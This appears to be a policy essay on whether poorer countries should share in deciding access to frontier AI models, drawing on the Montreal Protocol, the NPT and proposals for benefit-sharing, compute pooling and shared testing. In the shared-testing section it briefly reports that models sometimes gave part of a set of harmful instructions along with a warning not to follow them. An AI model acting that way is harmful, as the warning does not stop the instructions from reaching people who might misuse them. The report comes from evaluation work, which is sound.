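Critics can argue that a Kenyan may want frontier models to be safe at least as much as an American does, and still object to a system in which only Americans decide what safety requires. Similarly, everyone who lives below a dam wants it to hold, but that doesn't mean the owner alone should decide when to open the gates, or open them without warning.

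The Indian Express' editorial on the first Mythos release, *Mythos challenge*, takes this position. It calls the threat obvious and says Anthropic's decision to start with about 50 companies might be well intentioned. But it questions whether one company should decide who gets early access to such a model, and argues that India should have a seat where countries negotiate the rules. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Making of a Mythos* reports that finance officials in several countries, including India, wanted the model to fix their own systems.

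Defenders can reply that someone has to be able to act quickly, that only the American government can inspect an American company's computers and order changes, and that a committee of 190 countries would be too slow to stop hackers from robbing banks. This is a good argument about the first few days of an emergency, but it doesn't justify denying affected countries a say in the criteria beforehand or a way to challenge the decision afterwards.

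Talk of a shared interest can also hide disagreement about what counts as harm. *Whose Safety?* (2026) draws on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that European thought passed off one kind of person as humanity in general. The paper found no attempt to address anti-Black racism in the AI safety research it examined, and it concludes that AI safety, as it stands, does not intend to save everyone. That conclusion is too strong, since a safeguard against an engineered pandemic protects people of every race, whatever its designers intended. But a system with that safeguard can still wrongly refuse some people loans, and those people would want a say in what the testers look for.

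Benefiting from a technology is also different from controlling it. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They contrast the Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons who kept the obstetric forceps secret for generations, with Volvo, which let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt for free. They distinguish this claim to benefit from a right to a say in governing the technology, which they think people probably also have. A generous company could therefore give people all the material benefits they are owed without giving them any say.

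### The Montreal Protocol

The best precedent for a safety treaty that took poorer countries' interests seriously is the Montreal Protocol of 1987. It restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. The most important were CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans.

Rich countries had released most of the CFCs, and poorer ones were just beginning to buy refrigerators. So the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year an extra ten years to comply. India and China stayed out anyway. They had more than a third of the world's people, and if most of their households had bought CFC refrigerators, they could have undone much of the reduction other countries achieved.

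The members agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund at a meeting in London in 1990. Rich countries promised $160 million for the first three years, and another $80 million if China and India joined, which both did within about two years. The fund covers the extra cost of doing without the chemicals. If a refrigerator factory in Pune needs new machines and retrained staff, the fund pays for them, but it doesn't pay for improvements the owner would have made anyway. When a foreign multinational owns part of the factory, the fund pays only for the local share.

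Seven developing and seven developed countries run the fund. If they can't agree, a decision needs a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of each group, so the donors can't outvote the recipients. The treaty also recognises that developing countries' ability to comply depends on the promised money and technology. A country that doesn't get them can report this, and the treaty's other members can't start proceedings against it until they have met to consider its case.

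Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries stopped producing CFCs for most uses by 1996. Developing countries froze their CFC use in 1999, halved it by 2005, cut it by 85 percent by 2007 and ended nearly all of it by 2010. Every country has now joined. Scientists expect ozone over most of the planet to return to its 1980 level around 2040. Donors have paid more than $4 billion into the protocol's fund for developing countries since 1991. Going by Epoch AI's estimate, Anthropic now spends about that much on compute and infrastructure every five weeks.

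The treaty didn't end technological dependence. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so joining was never entirely a free choice. Indian companies that wanted to make one of the main replacement chemicals complained that foreign patent holders refused to license it on reasonable terms. Some replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and since 2016 members have been negotiating and carrying out a second switch. But the factory in Pune owned its new machines and could keep using them whatever the donors did next.

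The comparison between CFCs and AI is flawed because every country eventually had to give up CFCs, whereas frontier AI rules let some countries keep what others can't have. A closer equivalent would be a treaty under which the United States and China also stopped training models above some limit.

Delayed deadlines wouldn't transfer well to AI either. Ozone damage builds up tonne by tonne, so a small exemption did little harm, whereas a single dangerous model could do enormous harm wherever its developer was. Compliance would also be harder to check, because scientists can measure CFCs in the atmosphere but have no similar way to detect a copied model file. In 2018, they found that someone was still releasing a banned CFC, and they traced much of it to eastern China.

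The most discouraging difference is bargaining power. China and India got money because they could have wrecked the treaty. Malawi can't build a frontier model, so other countries don't need to pay it to refrain from building one.

### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 looks more like frontier AI rules, because it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons. The other members promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, the treaty promised "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful nuclear energy, and the five agreed to negotiate towards disarmament.

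The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised peaceful nuclear technology but set no timetable for it and had no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund. Help with nuclear medicine and power depends largely on voluntary contributions. After India, which had not joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device in 1974, supplier countries tightened their export rules, which also affected countries that had complied with the treaty. Dennis and colleagues observe that the treaty made the world safer but also created lasting inequalities, which have become more contentious over time.

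The comparison with AI fails because peaceful and harmful uses of AI are harder to separate technically. Power stations usually run on uranium enriched to about 5 percent, while a bomb needs around 90 percent, and inspectors can measure the difference. An AI model that can fix a program can usually attack it too, and anyone who holds the weights can train out the filters that companies use to block the attacks. It is therefore much harder to make countries a credible promise of AI for peaceful use.

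*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that sharing AI's benefits could be a deal rather than charity. It cites biodiversity agreements under which poorer countries offer access to genetic resources or help in preventing accidents with modified organisms. Such accidents in the South could threaten rich countries, as could the misuse of AI there, and this gives poorer countries a little of the bargaining power they otherwise lack.

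### The trouble with gifts

The easiest way for a rich country or company to help is to give away access to its own models. Critics usually object that the recipient is still a customer and will eventually have to pay. A useful test of any such help is what the recipient could still do the day after the donor stopped. The factory in Pune could still do a great deal.

The four-year, $200 million partnership between Anthropic and the Gates Foundation is harder to judge. Anthropic says the largest part will go to health in low- and middle-income countries, including faster work on vaccines and better forecasts of malaria and tuberculosis. The partners are also making apps that teach children in sub-Saharan Africa and India to read and count. OpenAI had announced a $50 million deal with the same foundation in January, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Gates Foundation are betting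 $200 million*.

If the funding stopped, a vaccine would still work, and people could still use the datasets on local crops and the benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that Anthropic has promised to release as public goods. But an app that sends every child's answer to Claude would stop working unless someone paid the bill or connected it to another model, and by then teachers might have built their lessons around it.

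Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, worry that a generation of health, education and farming systems will rely on one commercial model, and that the model's maker will write the tests. They therefore want the partnerships behind these systems to pay for independent evaluation and for open testing tools that work with any company's model. They also want funders to put a publication requirement in the contract, before the findings are known.

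These conditions would help. If a ministry has a good test of whether a reading app works in Hausa, it can try another model and see whether children do just as well. That makes switching easier and gives the ministry something to bargain with. But the ministry would still have to pay the next supplier and get its records out of the old system. It would get a better deal if the contract also required records in a format that other software can read, and a working version of the app on an open-weight model. That would cost the donor very little compared with $200 million, and a company that only wanted to help would have no obvious reason to refuse.

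### Agreements to share the benefits

Under other proposals, governments would arrange sharing through agreements with each other. Dennis and colleagues distinguish three kinds of sharing: resources for building AI (such as chips and training), access to finished models, and money made from AI.

Shared access has the same weakness as the Gates partnership, on a larger scale. A country might plan its health service around a promised model, and the donor might then change its mind. Dennis and colleagues warn that this could leave the country worse off than if it had never received the promise. They also describe how a powerful state could use sharing to coerce others, by restricting a technology that would have spread anyway and then offering to lift the restriction in return for concessions.

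Giving countries money works better, because they can spend it on whatever makes them less dependent. One proposal, the Windfall Clause, would have AI companies commit in advance to give away part of any enormous profits, but the precedents aren't encouraging. OpenAI once capped what its investors could earn and promised the rest to a non-profit, but later gave up the cap. Only five of 31 rich countries met the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023.

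*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes AI development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks. Control of such a fund would matter as much as its size. If it copied the Multilateral Fund's voting rule, donors couldn't make every grant conditional on buying products from their own companies.

A government could also raise money itself. *Position* (2026), a paper that supports taxing AI by use, points out that only the countries where AI companies and chips are located can tax them. A tax on use would let Kenya collect revenue from the AI that Kenyans use, without waiting for a donor. This tax would easily pass the test for gifts. But Canada and India dropped taxes on foreign technology companies under American pressure, and Kenya has less bargaining power than either.

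### Guaranteed access

With a legal guarantee, the recipient would still be a customer, but it would have some of the rights that customers usually want. Woodward and Rogoyski have proposed published criteria, consultation and remedies, and a right of appeal would strengthen these. Prior notice is useful even if the appeal fails, because a hospital with sixty days' notice can test a replacement before switching.

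The difficulty is making a government keep its word. Nuclear energy offers a partial answer. In 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency opened a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, funded by about $150 million from donors. A country whose supplier cuts it off can buy from the reserve without the supplier's permission if it meets conditions the agency set in advance, including a clean record with inspectors.

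An AI version of a uranium reserve might keep a copy of a recent model, and enough chips to run it, with a neutral organisation outside the producer states. Countries that met the conditions could keep using the model during a suspension. The organisation would need excellent security, because another copy of the weights would be another target for theft. The reserve would also need a new model every year or so, whereas uranium doesn't go out of date. It couldn't serve anyone if the model itself was dangerous, but it would protect a hospital's access during a political dispute, when cutting the hospital off does nothing for safety.

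### Pooled compute

Regional compute would do more than guaranteed access to reduce what a country has to ask for. Gill and Dhar propose modelling it on the computing grid that serves CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which links 170 centres in 42 countries and gives more than 12,000 scientists access to the same data. Gill and Dhar argue that the grid worked because its members invested in shared rules and security as well as machines. India has promised 38,000 AI chips at subsidised rates, but a researcher in Accra can't use them without an agreement about access, scheduling and data.

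A regional centre a tenth that size would need about $95 million of chips at $25,000 each, or less than $2 million for each member of the African Union. Buildings, power and staff would add a good deal to that cost. The centre could run open-weight models for ministries across the continent and adapt them to local languages.

The comparison with CERN is too optimistic in one respect. Physicists can split their computing into many independent jobs and send them to different countries. Running an AI model for thousands of users can be split up similarly, but training a large one works best with all the chips in one place and very fast connections between them. A shared pool of chips could therefore make African countries less reliant on foreign clouds long before it let them train anything near the frontier.

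A regional centre would pass the test for gifts fairly well, since its chips would keep working if donors left. Replacing them would still require American or Chinese suppliers, and probably an export licence. A seller might also demand monitoring devices in the hardware, and Dennis and colleagues warn that such conditions could limit how freely countries use it. If the centre did the monitoring itself and let outside inspectors check its records, the seller could learn whether anyone was training a dangerous model but would not gain the power to shut off the chips.

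### Shared testing

Shared testing is the cheapest of these proposals, and Kenya has already tried a version of it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes joint tests by several countries' AI safety institutes. The institutes discussed which kinds of harm to look for, but Singapore had designed the tests, and Kenya labelled and analysed the models' answers in Kiswahili. The work produced useful findings, for example that models sometimes gave part of a set of harmful instructions along with a warning not to follow them.

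But Kenya had access to the models only through the joint exercise, with no documented right to renew that access. Uhura, a project that tests models in African languages, also depended on donated access, in the form of credits from the companies whose models it was testing. A company that disliked Uhura's findings could presumably decline to renew the credits.

Segun and colleagues' African institute would be better placed if several governments funded it and bought access on ordinary commercial terms. It would gain still more from a rule barring members' ministries from buying any model whose developer refused to let the institute test it, because developers would then have a reason to cooperate that didn't depend on their goodwill.

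Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the main obstacle is a lack of money rather than a lack of skill. They found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and much of Asia over ten years. Britain has 524 firms that sell such services. Galdon Clavell's organisation is paid to do this work and so has an interest in the conclusion, but its own cases are good evidence that testing is worthwhile.

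An audit in one Latin American country examined a system that scored 3.9 million children to find those at risk. The developers reported 0.94 on a common measure of accuracy, yet the system missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families. The institutions that commissioned the audit received it in March 2020 but never published it. Although the system wasn't a frontier model, a ministry that buys one could be misled in the same way. A local institute with a duty to publish would be much harder to ignore.

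### Would the powerful agree?

The Montreal Protocol suggests that powerful countries accept a fairly designed treaty when it also serves their interests. American chemical companies expected to sell replacements for CFCs, and rich countries needed India and China to join.

*Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that the US government has similar reasons to share AI's benefits, including money or monitored access to the best models, because it could get international agreements in return. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, stress how much the rivalry between the United States and China affects who gets what. That rivalry can help a poorer country, since each side wants it as a partner. But a government competing for partners would prefer ones that can't leave, so it may pay for a ministry's subscription while refusing to fund what the ministry would need in order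 to cancel it.

Safety also limits what anyone can offer. Google DeepMind (2023) discussed an international project to spread AI's benefits and acknowledged that this goal could conflict with preventing the spread of dangerous technology. A government may have good reason to offer access through its own companies' servers instead of handing over model weights, even though this keeps the recipient dependent.

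African governments can take several of the best measures without Washington's or Beijing's agreement. They can set up a testing institute, require exportable records in their contracts and store open-weight models while they remain available. They do need agreement for anything that involves new chips or guaranteed access to closed models, and the politics of getting it look much less promising.

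Brazil could easily use the November chip rule to test how much producer states care about dependence. It could ask Washington to extend the exemption for American-owned companies to any Brazilian company that accepted regular inspections. If Washington refused without giving a security reason, it would be fair to conclude that this part of the rule had a purpose other than security.
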